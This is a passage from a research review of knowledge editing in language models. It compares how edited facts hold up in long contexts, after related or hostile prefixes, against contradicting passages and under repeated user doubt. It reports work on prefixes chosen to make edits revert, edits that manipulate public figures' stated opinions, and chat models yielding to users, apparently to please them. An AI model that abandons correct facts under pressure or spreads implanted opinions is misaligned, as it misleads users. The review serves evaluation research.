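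The articles also contain errors that would not show up in a one-line answer. One says that Nintendo created the iPod and, in the next sentence, that Apple did. After an edit to Paul Guimard's birthplace, the article about him described a Russian cosplayer born in the 1980s, while the related article still described the original man. An edit that moved the band Barren Earth to Sydney also changed its members and musical style. These examples come from the lowest-rated articles, so they show the kinds of error but not how common they are.

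Scores on the usual short tests correlated only weakly with how well an article reflected the edit (0.10 to 0.17), and their correlation with factual and internal consistency was close to zero. Unreliable rating may partly explain this. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the human raters' agreement was about 0.35 overall and −0.02 on internal consistency. They agreed much better, at 0.55, on whether an article reflected the edit, so the weak correlation there is more convincing.

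Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025) set a harder task in *DocMEdit*. The model receives the 2023 introduction to a Wikipedia article and has to produce the 2024 version using facts edited into the model, an average of 2.8 per article. They scored how much of the new facts' content appeared in the rewritten text. Llama 2 scored 0.5% without editing, 2.5% with MEMIT, 7.2% with fine-tuning, 12.2% with IKE and 23.9% with SKEME, which retrieves facts from a knowledge graph.

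Performance also declined with length. In the shortest group, up to 512 units for the old and new text combined, MEMIT and fine-tuning did worse than no editing. Between 512 and 1,024, only the two retrieval methods helped, and beyond that nearly every method failed. The paper does not define the unit, but it gives the average CounterFact answer a length of 6.65, which makes sense only in characters. If so, 1,024 units is about 170 words. ROME and MEMIT had worked on longer passages in the tests by Ma and colleagues, so length is unlikely to be the main problem. The task itself is a more probable cause, because the model must copy most of a text while overriding any outdated statements in it.

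Other researchers edit a model so that its new answer is a whole paragraph. *AnyEdit* (2025) found that changing the vector at a single token works poorly when the answer exceeds about 100 tokens, because the change has less and less influence on later words. According to *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026), models also recall facts from late in such a paragraph less accurately, and depend on seeing the text that preceded those facts. If the paragraph gives Messi's date of birth and then his World Cup win, the model may fail to answer a question about the World Cup alone because the earlier text is missing.

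Tests of this kind often measure how closely the output matches a reference text. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026), for example, uses word-overlap scores on one of its two long-form datasets. A model can score well by reproducing the reference text, even if it cannot use the facts in it.

### How short the "long" tests are

The table lists the amount of text or conversation in the main tests. Word counts for dialogues and documents are estimates.

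| Test | Material | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Sentence before the question | At most 20 words |
| Dai and colleagues | Text before the question | Up to 200 tokens |
| Ma and colleagues | Passage before the question | About 300 words |
| Ma and colleagues | Dialogue before the question | 3 to 5 turns, 240 to 400 words |
| Huang and colleagues | Repeated challenges | Up to 10 turns |
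| Rosati and colleagues | Article written by the model | About a paragraph |
| Zeng and colleagues | Old and new document together | About 250 words on average |

A passage of 300 words is roughly 400 tokens, a tenth of what Llama 2 can take in at once, and many newer models accept more than 100,000 tokens. No published test appears to check whether an edited fact holds after a document of many thousands of tokens, after dozens of turns of ordinary conversation in which nobody disputes it, or throughout an answer several pages long.

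A test of edited facts in long contexts would need to include unedited facts for comparison, because a general weakness with long inputs could otherwise look like a failed edit. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) found that unedited models do worse on longer inputs even when the added text is only blank space, though closed models such as GPT-4o were generally less affected than open ones.

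## Which words earlier in the prompt bring the old fact back?

Earlier text can weaken an edit through its wording as well as its length, and a single sentence can be enough to bring back the old fact. After the Tim Cook edit, for example, a question about who is in charge of developing the iPhone can bring back "Apple", even though it names neither Cook nor the company. Park and colleagues built a benchmark called CHED (Contextual Hop Editing Dataset) to find out which kinds of words have this effect.

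### How CHED chooses its words

CHED starts from the edits in CounterFact. For each one, Park and colleagues collected everything that Wikidata links to the subject, the old answer or the new answer. One edit changes Michael Jordan's sport from basketball to soccer. The linked items include Magic Johnson for Jordan, FIBA (the international basketball federation) for basketball, and football for soccer. After filtering, the collection held 4.3 million words for 21,782 edits. Many of these words carry little information about any particular fact. "English" appears 10,664 times, but "Magic Johnson" appears only once.

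Rare neighbours of the old answer lower efficacy more than common ones. In a trial with 1,000 MEMIT edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, sentences containing rare neighbours lowered it from 90.9% to 72.7%, while those containing common neighbours lowered it only to 88.0%. CHED therefore takes the ten rarest neighbours and keeps the five closest in meaning to the subject or answer they belong to. This selection makes the test only slightly harder. In a trial on 5,000 records, efficacy fell to 69.1% with the selected neighbours of the old answer and to 71.7% with randomly picked ones.

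GPT-4o mini then wrote a sentence around each word, following instructions to lead into the edit prompt without naming the subject or either answer. The sentence for FIBA begins "FIBA regulates international competitions". A second set of sentences names the subject, the old answer or the new one. Some sentences are awkward because the rare neighbours include items such as "GBBHM", a location code for Birmingham. GPT-4o mini also rated how well the sentences led into the facts, giving them an average of 3.4 out of 5.

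### Results for 1,000 edits

The table shows how often Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave the new answer and left out the old one within 50 tokens. Each edited model contained 1,000 edits. PMET is a variant of MEMIT.

| Text before the edit prompt | Word in the Jordan example | Unedited | MEMIT | PMET | FT-M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 1.3 | 90.9 | 79.1 | 73.7 |
| Names the subject | Michael Jordan | 1.1 | 86.4 | 67.8 | 69.4 |
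| Names the old answer | basketball | 0.4 | 46.4 | 36.0 | 67.0 |
| Names the new answer | soccer | 40.1 | 93.6 | 85.2 | 69.6 |
| Word related to the subject | Magic Johnson | 0.9 | 82.2 | 65.7 | 67.1 |
| Word related to the old answer | FIBA | 0.9 | 72.7 | 57.6 | 63.7 |
| Word related to the new answer | football | 13.0 | 88.0 | 76.3 | 65.8 |

Naming the old answer in the prefix roughly halves MEMIT's success rate, and a word related to that answer lowers it by 18 points. Words related to the subject lower it by about half as much, though some of them, like Magic Johnson, are as closely related to the old answer as to the subject. The pattern is the same on Mistral-7B-Instruct, where MEMIT's success rate is 86.5% without a prefix, 50.5% when the prefix names the old answer and 71.0% after a related word. Even CoRE, which Park and colleagues designed to resist such prefixes, falls from 92.4%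 to 55.4% on Llama when the prefix names the old answer.

FT-M seems much more robust, but it damaged the model. The average score on five tests of general ability fell from 49.9 to 16.6, and the model's text became very repetitive. EMMET, another relative of MEMIT, kept 78.0% when the prefix named the old answer, but the edited model's general ability score was 7.4. A model that produces the new answer regardless of the prefix will do well on this test, even if it is damaged in other ways.

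A model also fails under this strict rule if it names a third sport, so a failure is not always a reversion. When Park and colleagues checked only the first ten tokens in a separate analysis, MEMIT succeeded 86.5% of the time after a word related to the old answer, compared with 72.7% in the longer test. If both tests used the same edits, at least half of the outputs that failed the longer test began with the new answer and went wrong later.

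### Random words and the user's turn

Any text before the prompt might lower the score, so Park and colleagues also tested sentences with the related word replaced by a random one, as well as random sentences. They also varied who supplied the text. In the plain version, the model continues the sentence and the edit prompt as one piece of text. In the user version, the sentence is the user's message and the edit prompt starts the model's reply. The table gives MEMIT's success within ten tokens, using the sentences for the old answer.

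| Text before the edit prompt | Plain text | User's message |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence with a related word | 86.5 | 73.9 |
| Sentence with a random word instead | 88.2 | 85.2 |
| Random sentence | 92.4 | 87.4 |

In plain text, it hardly matters whether the word is related. Swapping it for a random one raises success by less than two points, and the average probability of the new answer is almost the same either way (70.6% and 70.0%). In the user's message, a related word lowers success by 11 points more than a random one does.

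Another of their tests seems to conflict with the plain-text result. Related words without a surrounding sentence lowered efficacy to 73.2%, almost exactly as far as the full sentences did. But that test let the model write up to 50 tokens, and a related word may mostly influence what the model writes after its answer. That would reconcile the two results.

Park and colleagues suspect that chat models give extra weight to what users write because their training rewards them for pleasing users. But the user version also adds the special markers that separate the turns of a chat. These could explain part of the difference, including all five points lost with random sentences. A fairer comparison would keep the markers and move the sentence from the user's turn to the model's own. The effect varies by editor. After a related word, PMET loses 12 points when the text moves to the user's message,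 while EMMET loses two.

Attention weights are another way to study these words. They determine how much the vector at each earlier token contributes to the one the model is computing. Park and colleagues averaged the weights over all layers and heads at the last step of producing the answer, then counted how often the chosen word received more attention than anything else in the prefix. In the unedited Llama model, this happened for 62% of the words related to the old answer and 41% of random words, compared with 21% expected by chance. After MEMIT edits, the figures were 59% and 45%.

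Related words attract attention, but they did so before the edit too. High attention also doesn't mean more harm, because words related to the new answer attracted the most (69% after MEMIT) but lowered efficacy by less than three points. Moving the text to the user's message raised the figures for both related and random words, which is consistent with the idea that chat models give extra weight to users' words.

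### Prefixes selected because they break edits

Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, deliberately looked for text that makes an edited model revert. In their main example, an edit changes the president of the United States from Joe Biden to Donald Trump. They tried three kinds of prefix:

- a Wikipedia summary of the old answer, up to three sentences long
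- the old answer repeated several times
- a question that names the subject and the old answer, such as "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?"

The table shows how often, in percent, Llama-3-8B-Instruct then gave the old answer for facts from CounterFact. The edits were probably made one at a time, since ROME kept 100% efficacy.

| Editor | Summary | Repetition | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | 35.2 | 34.5 | 33.7 |
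| MEMIT | 52.8 | 40.2 | 37.2 |
| ROME | 55.0 | 61.7 | 38.4 |
| PMET | 70.3 | 66.7 | 39.3 |
| AlphaEdit | 72.5 | 68.2 | 34.5 |

These percentages cover only cases that had already caused a reversion with at least one of three editors. Xie and colleagues started with facts that the unedited model answered correctly. They edited each fact with ROME, tried the prefixes, and kept the cases in which the model gave the old answer. They did the same with MEMIT and MEND and combined the three sets. They do not report how many cases failed to qualify, so the overall rate can't be calculated. If one case in ten had qualified, for example, AlphaEdit's 72.5% would represent reversions in about 7% of all cases, plus any among the cases that the filter removed.

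The set is also small. The percentages for the summary prefix are consistent with about 91 prompts from 59 edits, so the margin of error on AlphaEdit's figure is roughly ten points either way. Each kind of prefix also has its own filtered set, so comparing the columns gives little evidence about which kind is most effective.

Comparisons between editors are more informative, though not entirely fair, because ROME, MEMIT and MEND were used in selecting the cases. AlphaEdit and PMET were not, yet they reverted more often than those three under the summary and the repetition. This ranking does not hold for other models. Under the summary, MEMIT reverted in 34.5% of cases on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the lowest rate of any editor, but in 74.2% on the 14B version, compared with 72.6% for AlphaEdit.

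### Copying or recall?

All three of these prefixes contain the old answer, as does the most damaging kind in CHED, so an edited model could give the old answer by copying it from the prompt rather than recalling it. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that unedited models assign a higher probability to any word that has already appeared in the prompt, an effect they call contextual entrainment. After "Japan is in Asia", "Asia" becomes more probable as the continent where Greece is located. The same happens with a single random word, such as "Promotion", whose normally tiny probability can rise by a factor of 10 to 100.

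Distracting text is seldom enough to change a well-known answer. On questions about capital cities, Llama-3.1-8B still ranked the right answer first, although the distracting answer rose from about 1,757th place to 37th on average. The text reduced the right answer's lead by about 3.1 logits (a logit is a word's score before conversion to a probability), which divides the odds by about 21. An edited fact may start with a much smaller lead. If an edit left "Amazon" 5.5 times as probable as "Apple", the same shift would make "Apple" about four times as probable as "Amazon".

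CHED partly shows how often such prefixes mislead an unedited model about its own facts. When the prefix named the false new answer, the unedited Llama model gave that answer without mentioning the true one in 40.1% of cases, up from 1.3% without a prefix. This rise of 39 points is close to the 44 points that MEMIT loses when the prefix names the old answer, so copying from the prefix could account for most of MEMIT's loss.

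The effect is smaller when a chat model answers a question. In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, Liu and Chu (2026) put one sentence before questions such as "Which country is Tokyo in?" and measured how often unedited models answered correctly.

| Sentence before the question | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B (base) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2 | 79.4 |
| True, about another subject ("Paris is part of France") | 73.0 | 44.7 |
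| False, about the same subject ("Tokyo is part of France") | 55.3 | 22.4 |

The base model, which has had no chat training, is far easier to mislead. CHED uses a chat model but gives it plain text to continue, which may make it behave more like a base model. That would explain why CHED's prefixes mislead the unedited model so often.

Related words should be better evidence of recall, because a model cannot copy "basketball" from a sentence about FIBA. Some copying is still possible, since CHED allows a sentence to contain an answer if the related word contains it, as "WikiProject Football" contains another name for soccer. More importantly, a word can suggest an associated answer even when the model has no such fact stored. Words related to the new answer raised the unedited model's rate of giving that answer from 1.3% to 13.0%, although it could not have been recalling false claims such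 as Jordan playing soccer.

That rise is about 12 points, while MEMIT loses 18 points after a word related to the old answer. Perhaps six points of that loss, then, come from the model's memory of Jordan in particular. This estimate is rough because one figure counts false answers and the other counts every kind of failure.

A sentence about Wimbledon would be a cleaner test. If it reduced "soccer" answers as much as a sentence about FIBA does, the old fact would have no special role. CHED has no sentences about a third answer. Another option would be to disable copying. When Niu and colleagues switched off 36 of the 1,024 attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B, the distracting capital fell back to about 1,290th place, with little effect on other tasks. If an edited model still reverted with its copying heads switched off, recall would be the more likely cause. Xie and colleagues traced reversions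 to particular attention heads, but their prefixes contain the old answer, so those heads may just be copying it.

Editing may also make a model easier to mislead in general. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) reports that sequential edits disturb how a model weighs a document against its own memory, even for facts that nobody edited. If so, an unedited model is too favourable a baseline, and some of the loss after 1,000 edits may be unrelated to the old answers.

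It is unclear whether larger models would copy less. In *Better and Worse with Scale*, Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) compared unedited Cerebras-GPT models with 111 million to 13 billion parameters. A false statement raised the wrong answer's score by 9.7 logits in the smallest model and 2.3 in the largest, but the boost to a random word grew from 0.8 to 2.0. Liu and Chu, who studied newer models of up to 72 billion parameters, found that larger models were slightly more prone to repeating a false sentence. They scored whole sentences instead of single words, which may explain the disagreement. CHED's results for models of 7 and 8 billion parameters may not apply to much larger ones.

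## What happens when the prompt contradicts the edited fact?

A prompt may assert the old answer rather than just mention it, such as when a search result or pasted article contradicts the edit. Suppose a user gives a model with the Tim Cook edit a news story about Cook running Apple, then asks where he works. Answering "Apple" counts as a reversion, but most users would consider it correct.

Facts change after training, so people usually keep a model up to date by putting newer text in the prompt. *Memory vs. Context?* gives the example of Argentina's men, who were football world champions until Spain beat them in the 2026 final. A model trained before that match can name the current champions correctly only if it trusts the prompt. But trusting the prompt is a mistake when the text is false or an attacker has planted it. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) therefore say that the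 right behaviour depends on the task. The model should use only the supplied text for some tasks, only its own knowledge for others, and both for the rest, where it should also report the disagreement.

A contradicting passage in the prompt should presumably override an edited fact about as often as it overrides any other fact the model knows. A count of how often edited facts revert therefore means little without the same count for unedited facts.

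### Unedited models usually follow the passage

In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked five chat models 450 questions, mostly about films and books, each preceded by one false sentence. The table shows how often the models adopted the false answer, in percent. The last column covers only 100 of the questions.

| Model | Sentence alone | After the model had given its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
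|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 85.1 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 53.4 | 70.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 72.5 | 50.6 |

Some of this deference is reasonable, since the models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly without help. But four of the five deferred almost as often on the best-known subjects. Fame made a difference mainly when a model had already answered. In that case, Claude adopted the false answer for 95.3% of the most obscure subjects and 71.7% of the most famous. The instruction had the largest effect, although it did not change the knowledge stored in the models.

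Instructions do not always work so well. Sun and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to ignore a passage and rely on its own knowledge. Its accuracy was 89.2% when the passage agreed with that knowledge, 71.8% when the passage made an implausible contrary claim and 33.7% when the claim was contrary but plausible. Their questions have more than one defensible answer, which probably makes a contrary passage harder to ignore than a sentence naming the wrong film director.

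Smaller open models vary more. For all 31 models in *Memory vs. Context?*, a fluent passage of about 120 tokens was more persuasive than a bare false statement, by a median of 19 percentage points. Larger models tended to keep their memorised answers more often. Rewording the question could change how often a model did so by up to 95 points, so a rate measured with one prompt is a poor guide to the rate with another.

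*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) found that passages in the prompt are least persuasive about facts that change over time or are in dispute. Facts that change are also the ones people most need to edit. Conflict does little harm in some tasks. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (2026) found that when models only had to turn supplied data into sentences, false data lowered the quality rating by just 0.05 points on a five-point scale, although a different AI judge put the effect at three to four times that.

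### A choice between the old answer and the new one

Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, tested edited models in conflicts like these. They took 1,000 zsRE questions on which Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answer differed from the true one, and edited the true answers into the model. They used AlphaEdit, RLEdit (which uses reinforcement learning to learn how to turn an edit into a weight change) and UltraEdit (which turns edits into weight changes without training). For example, when asked who discovered 14 Irene, the old answer is Aubert and the new one is John Russell Hind.

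In their self-assessment test, Gu and colleagues give the edited model the question with the old and new answers as options A and B, and ask for a single letter. A second version adds an "uncertain" option. Since both answers appear in the prompt, simple copying should not favour either. They call it surface compliance when a model writes the new answer to an open question but does not choose it in this test.

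With AlphaEdit, the edited model wrote the new answer 78.0% of the time and chose it 79.4% of the time. With RLEdit, it wrote the new answer 72.5% of the time but chose it only 41.9% of the time, and with UltraEdit the rates were 58.5% and 37.3%. If both sets of scores cover the same 1,000 edits, surface compliance affects at least 42% of the new answers the model wrote after RLEdit and at least 36% of those it wrote after UltraEdit. A comparison score would have missed this, because after RLEdit the new answer's log-probability exceeded the old one's by 8.2 on average, which corresponds to odds of about 3,500 to 1.

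Gu and colleagues conclude that such edits imitate the new answer without replacing the old belief. But choosing a letter is a different task from writing a name, and the unedited model's written and chosen answers also differed. Gu and colleagues had kept only questions on which it gave the same answer to the question alone and after reading a passage it had written itself, and they call these answers firm beliefs. The model still chose the other option 33.7% of the time, perhaps because seeing the true answer helped the model recall it. A mismatch between writing and choosing is therefore not specific to edited facts, and it is only moderately more common after RLEdit and UltraEdit. *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution* (2026), which uses a similar probe, describes showing both answers together as a highly adversarial way to prompt a model.

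### Four kinds of passage

Gu and colleagues then put a passage of about 60 words before the question. They used four kinds:

- a passage supporting the old answer, written by the unedited model
- a passage supporting the new answer, written by another model, DeepSeek-V3.2
- an unrelated passage, such as a description of a Scottish country house
- a passage supporting a third answer, which contradicts both of the others

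The first passage about 14 Irene describes it as a radioactive isotope that Aubert discovered. The second correctly describes it as an asteroid that Hind found in 1851, and the last credits the astronomer Karl Ludwig Harding. A separate model checked that each supporting passage implied its answer. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each model chose the new answer.

| Editor | No passage | Unrelated | For the old answer | For the new answer | For a third answer |
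|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.7 | 17.6 | 14.0 | 88.5 | 31.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 79.4 | 69.4 | 5.9 | 93.5 | 53.6 |
| RLEdit | 41.9 | 21.9 | 15.9 | 89.1 | 36.6 |
| UltraEdit | 37.3 | 20.0 | 14.5 | 88.9 | 30.1 |

One short passage supporting the old answer almost eliminates AlphaEdit's effect. A passage supporting a third answer also lowers the score, by 26 points, but that figure is hard to interpret because the third answer was never among the options. A model that accepted the passage's answer, Harding, still had to choose between Aubert and Hind. Gu and colleagues describe the result as a "cognitive deadlock", partly because models answered "uncertain" more often when the test allowed it. But "uncertain" is a sensible reply when the passage's answer isn't listed. Adding Harding as an option would have shown how many models followed the passage.

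The table also contradicts several claims in the paper's text. In the table, RLEdit and UltraEdit score above the unedited model both without a passage and with an unrelated one, but the text says they score below it. RLEdit's eight-point lead without a passage is too large to be chance with 1,000 questions, while UltraEdit's lead of under four points could be chance. The unedited model also gains the most from passages supporting the new answer, 55 points against 52 for UltraEdit, 47 for RLEdit and 14 for AlphaEdit, but the text says these passages help edited models more.

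The paper's text relies on charts that may cover only some of the questions. One chart's caption describes these as cases of surface compliance, while the appendix describes them as cases where the model chose the new answer but failed to write it. Either rule selects questions partly by the outcome being measured, so the table is more reliable. It supports the narrower finding that RLEdit changed the model's choices a little and UltraEdit hardly changed them.

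Even RLEdit's eight points may depend on the format. When Gu and colleagues varied the wording and the order of the options for the unedited model, its average rate of choosing the new answer ranged from 38% to 51%. They do not report the same check for the edited models.

### Editing the same facts again

Gu and colleagues edited the same 1,000 facts two more times. The second round replaced each true answer with the false third answer, for example making Harding the discoverer of 14 Irene, and the third round restored the true answer. The table shows how often the AlphaEdit model chose the answer inserted in the latest round. In the last column, the passage supports the false answer in rounds one and three and the true answer in round two.

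| Round | Inserted answer | No passage | Unrelated | For the original answer | For the inserted answer | For the remaining answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | 79.4 | 69.4 | 5.9 | 93.5 | 53.6 |
| 2 | False | 56.6 | 28.0 | 7.5 | 93.8 | 47.6 |
| 3 | True | 56.8 | 64.6 | 13.5 | 96.0 | 60.8 |

Without a passage, RLEdit fell from 41.9% to 8.4% and then rose to 27.8%, while UltraEdit fell from 37.3% to 8.0% and then rose to 34.2%. Gu and colleagues infer that conflicting edits leave residues in the weights that make the fact permanently harder to restore.

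The second round is weak evidence for this. The unedited model already chose the true answers a third of the time, but the paper doesn't report how often it chose the false ones, which may have been harder to insert from the start. The third round uses the same answers as the first, so comparing those two is fairer, but by then the model had received 3,000 edits instead of 1,000. An experiment could separate the two explanations by first making 2,000 edits to other facts and then inserting the true answers once.

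AlphaEdit's losses are also uneven. Without a passage, its score is 23 points lower in the third round than in the first. With an unrelated passage it is only five points lower, and with each of the other three it is higher. Adding an unrelated passage lowered the score in the first round but raised it in the third. A permanent residue ought to have a more consistent effect.

Traces of an earlier answer may still remain after an edit. *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2023) introduced a dataset of conflicting edits to test whether the model gives the later answer. *OneEdit* (2024) cites evidence that fine-tuning, ROME and MEMIT leave traces of earlier edits to the same fact, and proposes undoing the previous edit before making a new one.

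### Weak edits or trusted passages?

AlphaEdit's fall from 79.4% to 5.9% is not proof that its edits are shallow, because the unedited model switched away from its own answers nearly as readily. The paper does not specify whether "uncertain" was an option in these figures. If it was not, the unedited model chose its learned answer 66.3% of the time without a passage and 11.5% of the time after a passage supporting the true answer. In that case, the model chose learned answers about 17% as often with the passage as without it, compared with about 7% for AlphaEdit's answers.

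That gap is only a rough measure of how much weaker the edits are. The learned answers were mistakes, like Aubert, so the model probably held them less firmly than well-known facts, and the true gap could be wider. The passages also weren't equally persuasive. Gu and colleagues screened the passages for the old answer by dropping any question on which the unedited model changed its answer after reading its own passage. They didn't screen the passages used against the learned answers for persuasiveness, which would make the edits look weaker than they are.

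Editing may also change how strongly any passage in the prompt affects a model's answers. After the AlphaEdit edits, switching from a passage supporting the old answer to one supporting the new answer raised the rate at which the model chose the new answer by 88 points, compared with 75 for the unedited model. With the old-answer passage, the edited model chose the new answer less often than the unedited model (5.9% against 14.0%), which a failed edit alone would not explain. RLEdit and UltraEdit barely changed the effect of switching passages.

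*Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* found changes of this kind on facts that nobody had edited. After 1,000 edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MEMIT made the model more likely to follow a false passage, while a gently tuned version of LoRA made it more likely to keep its own answer. Both methods also made the model's confidence a less reliable sign that its answer was correct, though random weight changes of a similar size had little effect on this. In a test that supplied a correct, an outdated and a misleading document for every question, accuracy fell from 59.2% to 45.4% after MEMIT and to 47.1% after LoRA.

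The most useful control so far comes from *Believe It or Not*, which tested Llama 3.3 70B with facts implanted by synthetic document finetuning. The finetuned model's belief in an implanted fact dropped sharply when a simulated web search returned a detailed account contradicting it. When the same tool gave the unedited model an equally detailed account supporting the false fact, that model moved towards the falsehood about as far as the finetuned model had moved towards the truth, for most types of fact. This suggests that the shifts came from a general tendency to follow supplied text. Web documents had the most influence and system prompts the least. But this kind of finetuning implants facts much more thoroughly than AlphaEdit does, so the result may not apply to weight editors.

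Other evidence suggests that edited facts are weaker than facts learned in pretraining. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) found that models lose edited facts more easily than pretrained facts when they are trained further on something else, even with no passage contradicting the edit. Together, the findings make it likely that most of the collapse in Gu and colleagues' test comes from models' reliance on passages in the prompt, and that weak edits add to it by an unknown amount.

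A direct test would compare edited and learned facts inside the same edited model, so that any general damage from editing affects both. The two groups of facts would need to match in popularity and in how confidently the model answers without a contradicting passage. The same writer would produce the passages for both groups, and the answer options would include every answer that a passage supports. If the passages overrode edited facts more often than learned ones, the edits would be weaker than ordinary knowledge. Equal rates would mean that the model follows the passage whether or not the fact was edited.

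## Can doubt and persuasion recover the old fact?

A user can challenge an edited fact without presenting a document that contradicts it. The mildest challenge is bare doubt, where the user says only that the answer is wrong. The user can also name the old answer, for example by insisting that Tim Cook works for Apple, or keep arguing over several turns. An edited model may abandon the new answer in each case, but bare doubt is the most revealing because the model has to produce the old answer without seeing it in the prompt.

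### A single expression of doubt

Ma and colleagues challenged edited facts in the chat versions of Llama 2, one edit at a time, by either doubting the new answer or naming the old one. Each prompt starts with the new answer, such as that the language of the Dehkhoda Dictionary is Russian. In the first version, the user replies that the answer is clearly "something else" and asks the model to rethink. In the second, the user is "pretty sure" that the language is Persian, and the prompt adds a reply, written as if by the model, that agrees and apologises. The model only has to finish the sentence that gives the corrected answer. This is a harsh test because the prewritten reply already concedes the error.

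Ma and colleagues report one combined result for the two prompts. The table shows the percentage of replies that gave the new answer, then the percentage that gave the old one.

| Editor | CounterFact, 7B | CounterFact, 13B | zsRE, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 16.9 / 40.7 | 44.8 / 42.9 | 40.1 / 37.8 |
| MEMIT | 24.2 / 33.9 | 58.7 / 39.1 | 47.3 / 35.2 |
| SERAC | 9.0 / 40.8 | not reported | 20.0 / 46.3 |
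| IKE | 1.3 / 49.3 | not reported | 7.4 / 47.4 |

IKE and FT-M had both handled long passages well, but here IKE almost never kept the new answer, probably because a later objection can cancel a fact supplied in the prompt. FT-M fell to 7.1% under doubt. Edits held up much better in the 13B model than in the 7B model, although the 13B model had been no more robust to long passages. Edits that reflect real changes in the world were also vulnerable. On GPT-J, the new answer survived in 46.3% of cases for ROME, 42.7% for MEMIT and 2.1% for in-context editing.

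The form of the question explains part of the loss. In a follow-up on 1,000 edits, Ma and colleagues had the ROME-edited model restate which fact the user was asking about, then answer with that restatement added to the input. When the user expressed doubt, the success rate rose from 16.9% to 75.5%. The objection was still in the text, but the input now ended with something close to the original edit prompt. One of the worked examples showed the model how to restate a doubting message, which must have helped.

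Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Edit*, scored the two kinds of doubt separately on 120 CounterFact edits. The table shows how often, in percent, the model still gave the new answer.

| Editor | Llama-2-7B, bare doubt | Llama-2-7B, old answer named | GPT-2 XL, bare doubt | GPT-2 XL, old answer named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1 | 66 | 17 | 3 |
| ROME | 3 | 41 | 36 | 7 |
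| MEMIT | 12 | 54 | 25 | 3 |
| IKE | 0 | 5 | 6 | 1 |

The two models show opposite patterns, so a single score for "doubt" hides a large difference. GPT-2 XL, which has had no training to follow instructions, does worse when the prompt contains the old answer, and seems to be copying it. Llama does worse when the user expresses doubt without naming the old answer, perhaps because it accepts the claim that the answer is something else, which rules out the new answer. When the user does name the old answer, the prompt ends by quoting the edit prompt and adding "should be", which may be enough to trigger the edit.

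Cao and colleagues also tested two methods that steer the model's internal vectors while it answers. Both check whether a prompt concerns an edited fact and, if so, push the model towards the new answer. They kept the new answer in at least 92% of cases on both models. They would presumably push towards it however good the objection was, so a high score does not necessarily show well-founded knowledge.

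### The same challenge, ten times

Huang and colleagues used a milder challenge but repeated it for up to ten turns. After the edited model answers a question from their benchmark of corrected errors, the user writes, "Your answer to the original question is wrong." The user then asks a yes-or-no question, for example whether El Cerro del Aripo is the highest point of Trinidad and Tobago. The score for each turn is the share of "yes" replies. Since the edits are true, a reliable model should keep answering yes.

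The wording favours the edit in one respect, because every challenge repeats the new answer and none names the old one, so a model that answered yes to everything would score 100%. Even so, every editor's score fell sharply on Llama2-7B, while ROME and MEMIT kept steady, fairly high scores on the other two models. The base model therefore seems to matter at least as much as the editor.

ICE and GRACE, the two editors that did best on the original question, both did poorly under challenge. Neither changes the model's original weights, but that doesn't fully explain the result, because LoRA, which trains added weights, also did poorly. ICE is a simpler version of IKE without worked examples, and its weakness matches IKE's result.

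A level curve over ten turns is weaker evidence that a model resists persuasion than it seems, because the user gives no new reason after the first turn, and once the model has said "yes" a few times, those replies make another "yes" more likely. The same effect could also keep a model answering "no" after it has switched once.

### Challenges to an edited opinion

A challenge can be more persuasive if it appeals to evidence. *Can Factual Opinions Be Edited (Manipulated) in Large Language Models?* uses 2,178 recorded positions of 261 US public figures, and each edit reverses one position. In one challenge, the user says it is "well-documented" that Kamala Harris supports higher taxes on the wealthy and asks why the model suggests that she opposes them.

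GPT-4.1 scores a reply 0 if it retreats from the new opinion, 1 if it keeps the opinion but offers no evidence or unsuitable evidence, and 2 if it keeps the opinion and offers suitable evidence. An average score of 0.65, for example, therefore means that between 33% and 65% of replies kept the new opinion.

When the challenge was the only message, ROME averaged 0.91 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, slightly below its 0.99 on the plain question. FT-M's average fell from 1.00 to 0.48. On Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, ROME's average fell from 1.30 to 0.98 and FT-M's from 1.09 to 0.66.

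The three-turn conversations used strengthened versions of these edits. A first edit changes the opinion, the edited model generates made-up evidence for it, and a second edit inserts the opinion and the evidence together. In each conversation, the user asks the plain question, challenges the answer, and then rephrases the challenge. The table shows average scores over 200 edits.

| Model and editor | Plain question | Challenge | Reworded challenge |
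|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, ROME with evidence | 1.71 | 0.65 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1, FT-M with evidence | 1.92 | 0.31 | 0.0 |
| Mistral, ROME with evidence | 1.84 | 1.09 | 0.57 |
| Mistral, FT-M with evidence | 1.92 | 1.01 | 0.51 |

By the third turn, almost every Llama reply had moved away from the new opinion, and at most 57% of the Mistral replies still expressed it. Inventing evidence made the edits look almost perfect when the models were asked the plain question, but it did not make them last.

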